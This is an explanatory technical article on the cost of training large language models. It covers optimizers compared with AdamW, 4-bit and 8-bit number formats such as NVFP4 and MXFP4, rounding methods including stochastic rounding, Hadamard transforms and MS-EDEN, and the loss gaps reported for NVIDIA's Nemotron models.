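# Whether optimizer and low-precision gains in AI training are running out

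## How number formats and optimizers make training cheaper

A large language model is a neural network, which computes its output through a long chain of simple arithmetic using billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training finds good values for these numbers. Most of the computing usually goes into pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over trillions of tokens of text. Training a leading model takes tens to hundreds of yottaflops, or roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA.

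Two ways of cutting the cost of training are older than large language models. One is to compute with fewer bits per number, because a chip can multiply short numbers faster than long ones. The other is to use a better optimizer, the rule that uses measurements of the model's error to adjust its weights. Researchers disagree about how much more either can save. NVIDIA's engineers present training in 4-bit numbers as a foundation for faster training of future models. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) retested ten optimizers against the standard one, AdamW, and measured gains well below the 1.4 to 2 times that earlier work had claimed.

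### One training step

Training repeats one step many thousands of times, each time on a fresh batch of text. The step begins with the forward pass, in which the tokens go through the network's layers and the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. At a loss of 2 nats, the typical probability given to the correct token is e⁻², or about 13.5 percent.

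The backward pass then runs through the layers in reverse and computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight rose by a tiny amount. The optimizer uses the gradient to update the weights, and the next step starts.

Nearly all of the arithmetic sits in the linear layers. Such a layer holds a matrix of weights W. It receives a matrix X with one row per token and does three matrix multiplications:

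- the output, Y = XW, in the forward pass;
- the gradient of the input, GWᵀ, in the backward pass, where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to Y; the layer below needs this product to continue the backward pass;
- the gradient of the weights, XᵀG, which goes to the optimizer.

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it has a million weights. Computing the output for one token takes a million multiplications and about a million additions. Computing each of the two gradients takes the same number of operations, so the total is about six million per token, or about six per weight.

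### Compute and loss

Six operations per weight per token is the origin of the usual rule for training compute, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out:

C = 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The rule leaves out the attention operations whose number grows with context length, which Kaplan and colleagues judged small for the wide models they studied. For Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the rule gives 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

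What this compute buys is a lower loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted their final losses with a formula that the field still uses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the final loss. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited number of optimizer steps on a limited sample of text. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data.

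In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data points from a published figure and found that the original constants were off because the fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their refit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these values, reaching a given loss takes the least compute at about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla. The original constants had implied about 70.

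The Chinchilla ratio is a run's training tokens divided by that optimum. Many developers go far past a ratio of 1 because a small model trained for a long time is cheap to run afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists Llama 3 8B at about 1,875 tokens per parameter, which is a Chinchilla ratio of about 94.

For a model of Chinchilla's size, the refitted formula gives a loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739 nats. No training can remove some 92 percent of that loss, so small percentage changes matter more than they seem to. If a cheaper method leaves the loss 1 percent higher, a model of this size would need about 2.3 times as many tokens to make up for it. A method that reaches the same loss with a fifth fewer tokens would lower the loss by only 0.3 percent if the number of tokens stayed the same. These conversions are rough. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy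 Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula fits its own data well but predicts larger runs from smaller ones poorly, and that the predictions get worse as the gap in compute widens.

### Numbers with fewer bits

A floating-point number is scientific notation in binary. One bit gives the sign, a few bits give the exponent (the power of two), and the rest, the mantissa, give the digits. For BF16, a 16-bit format, *ZipCCL* (2026) writes the value as

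(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × 1.mantissa

Exponent bits determine how large or small a number can get, and mantissa bits determine how finely the format divides the space between consecutive powers of two. A name such as E4M3 means four exponent bits and three mantissa bits. The table shows 3.3 rounded to the nearest value in each format.

| Format | Sign, exponent, mantissa bits | Largest value | 3.3 becomes |
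|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3.3 (to seven digits) |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | about 65,500 | 3.3008 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3.2969 |
| FP8, E4M3 | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 3.25 |
| FP8, E5M2 | 1, 5, 2 | 57,344 | 3.5 |
| FP4, E2M1 | 1, 2, 1 | 6 | 3 |

The move down this table took less than a decade. In 2017 *Mixed Precision Training* showed that networks trained with FP16 arithmetic could match FP32, provided that a master copy of the weights stayed in FP32. This copy is needed because updates are small. The next FP16 value above 1.0 is about 1.001, so adding 0.0001 to a weight of 1.0 leaves it unchanged, however often the update is repeated. In a speech model, updating the FP16 weights directly caused a relative accuracy loss of 80 percent.

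*A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (Kalamkar, Mudigere and colleagues, 2019) tested BF16, which gives up mantissa bits to keep the full range of FP32. Training with BF16 matched FP32 results in the same number of iterations, without changing any settings. BF16 is still the most common format in language-model training, according to *ZipCCL*.

FP8 followed in 2022, when Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues proposed E4M3 for weights and layer inputs and E5M2 for gradients, which need more range (*FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*). They simulated these formats on models of up to 175 billion parameters. At 22 billion parameters, the FP8 run ended with a perplexity (e to the power of the loss) of 7.24, against 7.21 for the 16-bit baseline, so its loss was about 0.2 percent higher.

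In September 2025, NVIDIA reported training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in a 4-bit format (FP4), with an FP8 run as the baseline. FP4 has only fifteen distinct values, from −6 to 6, so it works only if small blocks of numbers share a scale factor that brings them into this range.

NVIDIA lists its Blackwell chips as doing 8-bit matrix multiplications at twice the BF16 rate, and 4-bit ones at four or six times the BF16 rate, depending on the chip model. On the same chips, 6-bit formats run no faster than 8-bit ones, so using fewer bits does not by itself increase speed. These rates also apply to only part of each training step. In the 4-bit run, the attention products, embeddings, normalization layers, master weights and some of the linear layers stayed in BF16 or FP32.

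### The optimizer

The gradient tells which way is downhill for each weight, but only for one batch, and it leaves open how far to go. AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, derived from the older Adam, answers this separately for every single weight w. In the form now usual for language models, and leaving out a correction that matters only in the first steps, it reads:

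m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η·m/(√v + ε) − ηλw

Here g is the weight's current gradient, m is a running average of its gradients, and v is a running average of their squares. β₁ and β₂ (unrelated to the scaling law's β) set how far back the averages reach; the defaults of 0.9 and 0.999 correspond to about 10 and 1,000 steps. The learning rate η sets the step size, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and λ is the weight decay, which steadily pulls the weight toward zero.

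Most of AdamW's effect comes from dividing by √v, which adjusts for differences in gradient size between weights. If one weight's gradient is 0.001 at every step and another's is always 10, plain gradient descent moves the second weight 10,000 times as far. Under AdamW, m/√v settles at 1 for both weights, so each moves by η per step. If a gradient keeps flipping its sign, m stays near zero while v does not, so the weight hardly moves.

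AdamW computes the update for each weight separately. The strongest alternatives, such as Muon and SOAP, are matrix-based, meaning they transform the update of a whole weight matrix at once. Wen and colleagues compare optimizers by token speedup, the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach a given loss divided by the number the new optimizer needs. They train a model with the new optimizer, then use a fitted curve to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to reach the same final loss at the same model size. If the new optimizer needs 16 billion tokens and AdamW would need 20 billion, the token speedup is 1.25.

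### Faster operations or fewer tokens

An example shows why the two kinds of saving differ. By the compute rule, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or 83 hours on a machine that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in BF16.

If two-thirds of that time goes to multiplications that the machine can do four times as fast in 4-bit numbers, those multiplications now take one-sixth of the original time. The other third is unchanged, so the whole run takes half as long. The token speedup in the other rows is the 1.25 from above.

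| Run | Tokens | Operations | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 with AdamW | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 83 |
| Mostly 4-bit, AdamW | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 42 |
| BF16, better optimizer | 16 billion | 0.96 × 10²⁰ | 67 |
| Both changes | 16 billion | 0.96 × 10²⁰ | 33 |

Lower precision speeds up each operation without changing how many are needed. It requires hardware that supports the format, and it doesn't help a developer who is short of training text. A better optimizer reduces both the operations and the text needed to reach a given performance, and it works on any chip. Measuring progress by the number of operations needed therefore captures the gain from the optimizer but misses the gain from the number format.

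The table overstates the savings from both methods. Rounding errors usually leave a low-precision run at a slightly higher loss, and the extra tokens needed to make up for that should be counted against its savings. Matrix-based optimizers do extra arithmetic at each step. *Survey of Optimizers* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of a method that uses 20 percent fewer tokens but takes 5 percent longer per step, which would raise the 67 hours to 70. The last row also assumes that the two gains multiply, which is true only if the better optimizer tolerates 4-bit arithmetic as well as AdamW does.

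The number of training tokens, D, is the batch size in tokens times the number of steps, so an optimizer that works well with larger batches can finish in fewer steps without training on fewer tokens. This shortens the run only if the developer has enough chips to process the larger batches in parallel.

### What it would mean for the gains to run out

The claim that these methods are exhausted can mean that they face a limit no later method can pass. Number formats have such a limit because a number needs at least one bit. Three halvings took formats from 32 bits to 4, and two more would reach a single bit. The practical limit may be higher. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) put every linear layer of an 8-billion-parameter model into 4-bit numbers using their best recipe, and training diverged after 300 billion tokens. With the last 15 percent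 of the layers in BF16, the same recipe ran to a trillion tokens. It is not known whether the divergence is due to 4-bit numbers themselves or to current recipes. The scaling law sets no comparable limit for optimizers. At a fixed model size, a better optimizer can shrink only the term B/D^β, but the formula sets no minimum on the number of tokens it would need.

Gains can also run out through shrinking returns, where each new method adds less than the one before. Wen and colleagues found that matrix-based optimizers, despite their different update rules, gave about the same token speedup of 1.3 on models below 520 million parameters. These methods seem to share a single gain, in which case another variant of the same idea would add little. The result is not evidence against an optimizer built on a different idea.

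Finally, a gain measured in small models can vanish in large ones. In the same experiments, the token speedup of matrix-based optimizers fell from 1.4 at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 at 1.2 billion. This possibility is the most damaging to forecasts about leading models, and the hardest to test, because those models have far more than 1.2 billion parameters. Small tests can also miss problems with low precision. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of their 4-bit recipes settled only well past 150 billion tokens, and that the weaker recipes often looked better at first.

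## How training in 4-bit numbers works

The fifteen values of an FP4 number in the E2M1 format are

0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6

and the negatives of the last seven. The gaps between neighbouring values grow with size: 0.5 up to 2, then 1 up to 4, and 2 between 4 and 6. The largest value is just twelve times the smallest positive one, which is far too narrow a range for all the weights or gradients of a layer.

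### Blocks that share a scale

Training software therefore splits each tensor (an array of numbers, such as a weight matrix) into short blocks, each with its own scale factor. It divides the numbers in a block by the scale factor, usually chosen so that the largest becomes 6, and rounds the results to FP4. Multiplying by the scale factor afterwards approximately recovers the original numbers. Blackwell chips support two formats that work this way.

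| | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per block | 32 | 16 |
| Scale factor of a block | 8 bits, E8M0 | 8 bits, E4M3 |
| Scale factor of the whole tensor | none | 32 bits, FP32 |
| Bits per number, with block scale | 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 | 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 |

An E8M0 scale has no mantissa, so it must be a power of two, but it covers a very wide range. An E4M3 scale can fit a block more closely, but its maximum is 448. NVFP4 compensates for this smaller range by first scaling the whole tensor with an FP32 scale, which adds negligible storage per number.

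The choice of scale format strongly affects training. In *FP4 All the Way*, Chmiel, Fishman and colleagues (2025) tested seven scale formats by training a 350-million-parameter model. E4M3 and E3M4 gave the lowest loss, while E1M6, which has a single exponent bit, made training diverge. Block size had a smaller effect, and shrinking blocks below 16 numbers helped little further.

This example, which ignores the tensor-wide scale, shows how an outlier affects the other numbers in its block. The block has eight numbers, and 6.6 is much larger than the rest. The largest FP4 value is 6, so the ideal block scale for NVFP4 is 6.6/6 = 1.1, and the nearest E4M3 value is 1.125. For MXFP4, the scale has to be 1 or 2. NVIDIA's engineers usually round up, here to 2, because a scale of 1 would leave 6.6 above the FP4 maximum. The last column shows the same block in NVFP4 without the outlier, where the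 scale can be 0.4375.

| Original | Divided by 1.125 | Nearest FP4 value | NVFP4 result | MXFP4 result | NVFP4 without 6.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| −0.2 | −0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.22 |
| −0.45 | −0.40 | −0.5 | −0.56 | 0 | −0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 1 | 1.13 | 1 | 0.88 |
| −1.3 | −1.16 | −1 | −1.13 | −1 | −1.31 |
| 2.6 | 2.31 | 2 | 2.25 | 3 | 2.63 |
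| 6.6 | 5.87 | 6 | 6.75 | 6 | |

With the outlier present, NVFP4 rounds 0.15 and −0.2 to zero, and MXFP4 rounds both of those and also 0.3 and −0.45 to zero. In NVFP4, a number rounds to zero if its magnitude is less than about 1/24 of the largest in its block, because it falls below 0.25 after scaling. MXFP4 does worse here because dividing by 2 turns the largest number into 3.3, which leaves the FP4 values 4 and 6 unused.

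### What runs in 4 bits

Full 4-bit training quantizes both inputs of all three matrix multiplications in a linear layer: XW for the output, GWᵀ for the gradient of the input and XᵀG for the gradient of the weights. X, W and G each appear in two of these products, but the software usually cannot reuse the quantized version from one in the other. To compute one entry of a product, the chip multiplies pairs of FP4 numbers, sums the results over a block, and multiplies that sum by the scales of the two blocks. This works only if the blocks run in the direction of the sum. For XW, the sum runs down the columns of W. For GWᵀ, it runs along the rows, so the same weight ends up in a different block with a different scale.

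Besides the master weights, attention, embeddings and normalization, several other parts of the training step use numbers longer than 4 bits. In the setup of *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, the chip adds up partial sums in FP32 and outputs the matrix products in BF16 or FP32. The optimizer's running averages and the weight gradients summed over parts of a batch stay in FP32, and the final layer, which produces token probabilities, keeps its original precision. Each training step makes a new rounded copy of the FP32 master weights.

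Some linear layers also need to stay in higher precision. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model kept the first two and last eight of its 62 blocks of layers in BF16, about 16 percent of the linear layers. In tests on a 1.2-billion-parameter model, training converged with the last four blocks in BF16 but not with the first four, which suggests that the last layers are more sensitive to low precision. These layers tended to have larger quantization errors in their weight gradients.

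### Forward error and gradient bias

Rounding W and X in the forward pass changes the function the network computes. Training can partly adapt, because the loss includes the effect of the rounding and the weights can move to values that round well, but the network still loses capacity. Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025) found in *Quartet* that rounding error in the forward pass acts like having fewer parameters, while errors in the backward pass act like having less training data. The useful measure in the forward pass is therefore the size of the error, which is smallest when each number is rounded to the nearest value.

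In the backward pass, it also matters whether rounding errors cancel out. A rounding method is unbiased if its average result equals the original number. Rounding to nearest is biased because it always rounds a given number the same way, for example turning 0.2 into 0 every time. If such errors push a weight's gradient in the same direction at every step, they build up in the weight as the optimizer updates it.

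Chmiel and colleagues work out the effect for a single weight w with the loss ½λ(w − w\*)², whose minimum is at w\*. The true gradient is λ(w − w\*). If rounding adds an error with average μ, the weight stops moving, on average, where the sum is zero:

λ(w − w\*) + μ = 0, so w = w\* − μ/λ

The remaining loss is μ²/(2λ). With λ = 1 and μ = 0.1, the weight ends up 0.1 away from the optimum, and the remaining loss is 0.005. This loss does not depend on the learning rate, so taking smaller steps or more steps would not reduce it. Unbiased errors, by contrast, only make the weight jitter around w\*, and a lower learning rate reduces the jitter.

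Bias therefore matters mostly in long runs. When Castro and colleagues quantized the backward pass of small models, rounding to nearest gave lower loss than unbiased rounding in short runs because its individual errors are smaller. Unbiased rounding did better in runs longer than about 400 tokens per parameter, which is 20 times the Chinchilla-optimal ratio.

### Stochastic rounding

The standard way to remove bias is stochastic rounding. If x lies between neighbouring FP4 values a and b, the chip rounds it up to b with probability (x − a)/(b − a) and otherwise down to a. A scaled value of 2.3 becomes 3 in 30 percent of cases and 2 in 70 percent, so the average is 2.3. In the worked block, 0.15 had a scaled value of 0.13. Stochastic rounding would turn it into 0.5 about 27 percent of the time instead of always rounding it to 0. The scale needs a small safety margin because a number above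 6, the largest FP4 value, could only be rounded down.

Stochastic rounding increases the average error in each number. Rounding 2.3 to nearest gives a squared error of 0.09, while stochastic rounding gives 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average. Chmiel and colleagues applied stochastic rounding to each of the six quantized inputs in turn and rounded the other five to nearest. Applying it to G in either gradient product, or to Xᵀ in the product that gives the weight gradient, lowered the training loss. The loss rose for the other three inputs, including both in the forward pass.

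*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* reports a similar pattern, except that stochastically rounding every tensor in the backward pass was hardly better than stochastically rounding only the gradients. In the same tests, stochastically rounding the weights or the layer inputs made training diverge.

### Random Hadamard transforms

A Hadamard transform spreads an outlier over its neighbours before rounding. It multiplies a group of d numbers by a matrix H whose entries are all +1/√d or −1/√d, arranged so that HHᵀ is the identity matrix. For d = 4, the transform turns

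(1, 0, −1, 8) into (4, −4, −3, 5)

The sum of squares is still 66, but the largest number has fallen from 8 to 5 and none is close to zero, so the group now suits a shared scale much better.

No separate step is necessary to undo the transform. If the software applies it to both inputs of a matrix multiplication, along the direction of the sum, the two cancel out:

(AH)(HᵀB) = AB

The cancellation is exact only without rounding. With rounding, the errors made on the transformed numbers remain in the product.

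The transform can also create outliers when the data happen to match a pattern in the matrix. For example, it turns (4, 4, 4, 4) into (8, 0, 0, 0). A random Hadamard transform makes such a match unlikely by first flipping the signs of randomly chosen numbers.

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* applies the transform to groups of 16 numbers, and only in the product XᵀG. Applying it to the other two products made a 1.2-billion-parameter model worse, possibly because the transform added more rounding error than it removed. Random signs made no difference at that size but helped the 12-billion-parameter model, as did using groups of 16 instead of 4. Agrusa and colleagues use groups of 128 in both gradient products and draw new random signs throughout training.

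### Scaling weights in one or two dimensions

A weight belongs to different blocks in the forward and backward passes, so it can have two rounded values. In the worked example, 0.3 became 0.56 in the block with the outlier and 0.22 in the block without it. If the forward pass uses 0.56 and the backward pass uses 0.22, the backward pass computes the gradient of a slightly different network from the one that produced the loss.

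NVIDIA's solution is two-dimensional scaling, in which each 16-by-16 block of weights shares one scale. A weight then rounds to the same value whether the chip reads the matrix by row or by column. But one outlier can now make the scale too coarse for 255 other weights instead of 15.

*Quartet II* (Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues, 2026) keeps one-dimensional blocks of 16, which requires rounding the weights a second time. After the forward pass has used the rounded weights, the software converts them back to longer numbers, transposes the matrix and rounds it again for the backward pass, with blocks along the new direction. The backward pass therefore starts from the same weight values as the forward pass, though the second rounding can change them.

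The evidence on which approach is better looks contradictory. In NVIDIA's 2025 tests on a 1.2-billion-parameter model, two-dimensional scaling beat one-dimensional scaling that used different blocks in each pass. But when Agrusa and colleagues replaced two-dimensional scaling with one-dimensional scaling and a second rounding in a 30-billion-parameter model, the training loss improved. This may be because the second rounding started from the already rounded weights, which keeps the two versions of the weights closer together than rounding the master weights twice would.

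### Four Over Six

The widest gap between neighboring FP4 values is from 4 to 6, so scaled values near 5 have the largest rounding errors. Cook, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of these errors in *Four Over Six* by quantizing a trained 8-billion-parameter model. Keeping the scale factors in high precision barely helped. By rounding only the values above a threshold, they traced the steepest loss of quality to values around 5.

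Their remedy is to choose between two scales for each block:

1. Quantize the block with its largest number mapped to 6.
2. Quantize it again with its largest number mapped to 4.
3. Convert both versions back and compare them with the original.
4. Keep the version with the smaller error.

The usual method maps the largest value in a block to 6. For the block (10, 20, 30, 40), this gives a scale of 6.5 after rounding to E4M3. Dividing 30 by the scale gives 4.62, which rounds to 4, and multiplying by the scale again gives 26. Mapping 40 to 4 instead gives a scale of 10 and scaled values of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the block has no error. The block (15, 30, 120, 180) is exact with the usual scale, but mapping 180 to 4 would turn both 15 and 30 into 22. Always using 4 made finished models worse, so the choice has to be made for each block.

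The extra work makes the quantization step less than 15 percent slower. The method cannot work with MXFP4 because the scale for 4 must be 1.5 times the scale for 6, and MXFP4 only allows scales that are powers of two, which differ by at least a factor of 2.

Cook and colleagues also combined their method, Four Over Six, with stochastic rounding of gradients. Panferov and colleagues point out that this reintroduces bias. Each of the two rounded versions is correct on average, but always keeping the one closer to the original favours some random outcomes over others. Panferov and colleagues therefore use Four Over Six only in the forward pass.

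### MS-EDEN

Stochastic rounding adds randomness to every 4-bit number. MS-EDEN, the method at the centre of *Quartet II*, removes bias with much less randomness:

1. Apply a random Hadamard transform to a group of 128 numbers.
2. Round the transformed numbers to the nearest NVFP4 values.
3. For each block of 16, compute a correction S = ⟨x, x⟩/⟨x, x̂⟩, where x is the transformed block, x̂ is its rounded version and ⟨ , ⟩ is the sum of products of matching entries.
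4. Multiply the block's scale by S and round the new scale stochastically to E4M3.

After a random transform, rounding to nearest gives the right direction on average, but the vector may be too long or too short. Multiplying the scale by S corrects the length. S usually lies between 0.94 and 1.06, and E4M3 scales are too coarse to represent such small adjustments. For example, if the scale is 1 and S is 1.025, the corrected scale should be 1.025, but the next E4M3 value after 1 is 1.125. Step 4 rounds to 1.125 in 20 percent of cases and to 1 in the rest, which gives an average of 1.025.

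Stochastic rounding is now used only for each block's 8-bit scale. In theory, the result is exactly unbiased only for very large groups, but Panferov and colleagues report that groups of 64 are large enough in practice. They also measured each method's error on normally distributed random numbers.

| Rounding method | Numbers per scale | Mean squared error (× 10⁻³) | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 16 | 9.0 | no |
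| Nearest, Four Over Six | 16 | 7.6 | no |
| Nearest, with or without Four Over Six | 256 (square) | 12.4 | no |
| Stochastic | 16 | 23.5 | yes |
| Stochastic, Four Over Six | 16 | 17.5 | no |
| MS-EDEN | 16 | 9.4 | yes |

MS-EDEN removes the bias with almost no more error than rounding to nearest. But it requires both inputs of a product to go through the same transform, so the backward pass can't reuse the forward pass's rounded weights. The table uses random numbers from a normal distribution, which lack the extreme outliers of real tensors, so it is a better guide to how the methods rank than to the size of their errors in training.

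Agrusa and colleagues found no clear benefit from using MS-EDEN on all tensors in the backward pass rather than on gradients alone. Their recipe uses MS-EDEN for the gradients and Four Over Six for the weights and layer inputs.

### When noise overtakes the gradient

Gradients are the hardest tensors to quantize. They spread over a wider range than weights, so more of them round to zero. The weights can adapt to rounding over many steps, but each batch brings new gradients. An error in GWᵀ passes back to every earlier layer, and an error in XᵀG directly enters the weight update.

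The useful signal also tends to weaken as training progresses, because the update depends on the average gradient over many tokens, which shrinks as the model approaches a minimum. Block scales, however, depend on the gradients of individual tokens, which can stay large while pointing in conflicting directions. When they do, the rounding noise stays large too.

Chmiel and colleagues derive a threshold for when this noise becomes harmful. They consider one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η. Let g be the true gradient with d components, H the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature of the loss, and σ the standard deviation of unbiased rounding noise in each component. The expected change in loss is

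ΔL = −η‖g‖² + ½η²(gᵀHg + σ² tr H)

The first term is the progress from moving downhill. The second is the loss added by curvature. Noise enters through tr H, the sum of the curvatures in all directions, because random errors push the weights a little in every direction at once. With the best possible learning rate, the step lowers the loss by

‖g‖⁴ / (2(gᵀHg + σ² tr H))

Chmiel and colleagues then look for the noise level at which this gain falls fastest as noise increases. If the curvature along the gradient equals the average curvature, the answer is

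‖g‖/√d = √3 · σ

The threshold is where a typical gradient component is about 1.7 times as large as the noise. The paper describes progress below it as negligible, but its formula implies a more gradual decline. If r is the size of a typical gradient component divided by the noise level σ, a step achieves r²/(r² + 1) of the noise-free gain. This fraction is three-quarters at the threshold and one-half where the noise and gradient are equal.

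The decline is steeper if nobody adjusts the learning rate. At the rate that would be best without noise, the fraction is 1 − 1/r², which is two-thirds at the threshold and zero at r = 1. This may explain the paper's toy experiment on a quadratic loss. Noise at half the critical level had little effect, noise at the critical level slowed training, and noise at twice that level, where r is 0.87, stopped training.

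The researchers tested this on a real network with 60 million parameters. After 1,000 steps, they switched to more precise gradients, which raised the ratio above √3, and the loss gap to the full-precision baseline closed. This is good evidence that gradient noise caused the gap in that model, but it does not establish √3 as the critical value, because a single switch cannot show what would have happened at other ratios. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, not AdamW.

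NVIDIA's engineers could not reproduce the benefit in a larger model, with 12 billion parameters. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* reports that switching only the backward pass to BF16 late in training brought no improvement, whereas switching only the forward pass closed most of the loss gap to FP8. The two findings would be compatible if NVIDIA's gradients never fell below the threshold, because forward rounding error would then be the main remaining cause of the loss gap. The gradients may have stayed above it because NVIDIA's batches of about 6 million tokens average out much of the rounding noise, and its Hadamard transforms reduce it further.

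## What 4-bit training costs in quality and returns in speed

A model with "NVFP4" in its name may have been trained at higher precision, because developers also round finished models to 4-bit numbers to make them run faster. This rounding saves nothing in pretraining. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) lists the base and post-trained versions of two new models in BF16, and separately lists the NVFP4 versions that NVIDIA made by quantizing the post-trained ones. Conversely, NVIDIA pretrained an earlier model, Nemotron 3 Super, in NVFP4 but published its base version in BF16.

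A 4-bit pretraining run is no faster than BF16 if it only simulates the 4-bit format. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's earlier NVFP4 pretraining work was simulated. Software rounded the numbers to NVFP4 values, and the chip then multiplied them in BF16. Such a run still shows what loss 4-bit training would reach.

### Loss gaps in long runs

That earlier work includes the 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens. NVIDIA trained a second model in FP8 on the same number of tokens, which provides an unusually good baseline. During the first 8 trillion tokens, while the learning rate was constant, the 4-bit model's loss stayed within 1 percent of the FP8 model's. The gap widened to slightly above 1.5 percent as the learning rate then fell to a hundredth of its peak.

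NVIDIA's 4-bit runs for its Nemotron 3 family used real 4-bit multiplications. These are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many small subnetworks, so only some parameters are active for any token. The smallest, Nemotron 3 Nano, has about 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. NVIDIA trained the released version in BF16 but also tested the model in NVFP4, where its loss gap to BF16 was below 1 percent. A larger model with 8 billion active parameters had a gap below 0.6 percent, which NVIDIA's engineers take as a sign that the gap shrinks as models grow.

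Two much larger models followed in 2026. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, that trained on 25 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, that trained on 20 trillion.

To estimate Ultra's loss gap without training a second full model, the engineers copied the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, trained each copy in BF16 for another 74 billion tokens, and compared it with the main run. The gap averaged less than 0.4 percent. Over the last 5 billion tokens of each comparison, it was 0.33, 0.34 and 0.03 percent, respectively. Training was diverging in both formats by the time of the third measurement, so the smaller gap there is not a sign of better quality.

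| Model | Tokens | Baseline | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12B dense | 10 trillion | full FP8 run | slightly above 1.5% |
| 8B dense, 2025 recipe | 1 trillion | full BF16 run | about 1.5% |
| 8B dense, 2026 recipe | 1 trillion | full BF16 run | under 1.2% |
| 30B mixture-of-experts, 3B active, 2026 recipe | 1 trillion | full BF16 run | under 0.81% |
| Mixture-of-experts, 8B active | 1 trillion | full BF16 run | under 0.6% |
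| Ultra, 550B, 55B active | 20 trillion | short BF16 continuations | under 0.4% |

The table's rows differ in more than model size, so the gap may not shrink with size as much as it appears to. Ultra's BF16 copies started from weights already trained in 4 bits for trillions of tokens, so a model trained in BF16 from the start might have been further ahead. The copies made after 5 and 10 trillion tokens also come from the constant-learning-rate phase, before the point where the gap widened most for the 12-billion-parameter model.

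The two rows for the 2026 recipe come from Agrusa and colleagues, who also trained the same models with NVIDIA's 2025 recipe. The newer recipe reduced the gap to BF16 by 0.24 percentage points on the 8-billion-parameter model and by 0.36 points on the 30-billion-parameter model. Three repeated runs of the older recipe differed by at most 0.06 percent in training loss, so the improvement is far larger than the noise, but most of the gap remained.

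Nemotron 3 Super and the comparison by Agrusa and colleagues both used AdamW, so neither tests whether 4-bit arithmetic works equally well with matrix-based optimizers.

### Layers that need more bits

All of these runs kept some linear layers at higher precision than 4 bits. Nemotron 3 Super kept its last layers in BF16, as the smaller models did, but it had more exceptions. Most of its sequence layers are Mamba layers, which keep a fixed-size summary of the earlier text instead of looking back at every token as attention does.

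| Part of Nemotron 3 Super | Format | NVIDIA's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Last 15 percent of the network | BF16 | stable training |
| Projections in the attention layers | BF16 | the model has few attention layers |
| Layers that predict several tokens ahead | BF16 | preserves this ability |
| Projections into and out of the experts' smaller vectors | BF16 | almost no effect on speed |
| Output projections of the Mamba layers | MXFP8 | too many values round to zero in NVFP4 |

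In Nano, up to 40 percent of the values in the Mamba output projections rounded to zero. When the engineers switched a Nano model's attention and Mamba output projections to NVFP4 after 500 billion tokens, its loss became worse than that of the run that kept them in higher precision.

Better rounding has not removed the need for these exceptions. Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of the 30-billion-parameter model in NVFP4 and tried four ways of rounding in the backward pass. The loss gap to BF16 kept growing throughout training with all four. They suspect that some layers need values NVFP4 cannot represent, a problem that reducing the average error would not fix.

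Keeping a few layers in BF16 slows training only slightly. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama-type model on 160 billion tokens with several 4-bit recipes. Moving the last four of its 32 blocks from NVFP4 to BF16 made training 2 percent slower and reduced the loss gap to BF16 from 1.34 to 0.87 percent.

NVFP4 also produced more weight gradients that were exactly zero in the layers that used it. By the end of Super's pretraining, the share of all parameters with zero gradients had grown to 7 percent. In a comparison on Nano over a trillion tokens, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zeros as BF16, and switching back to BF16 returned the count to normal.

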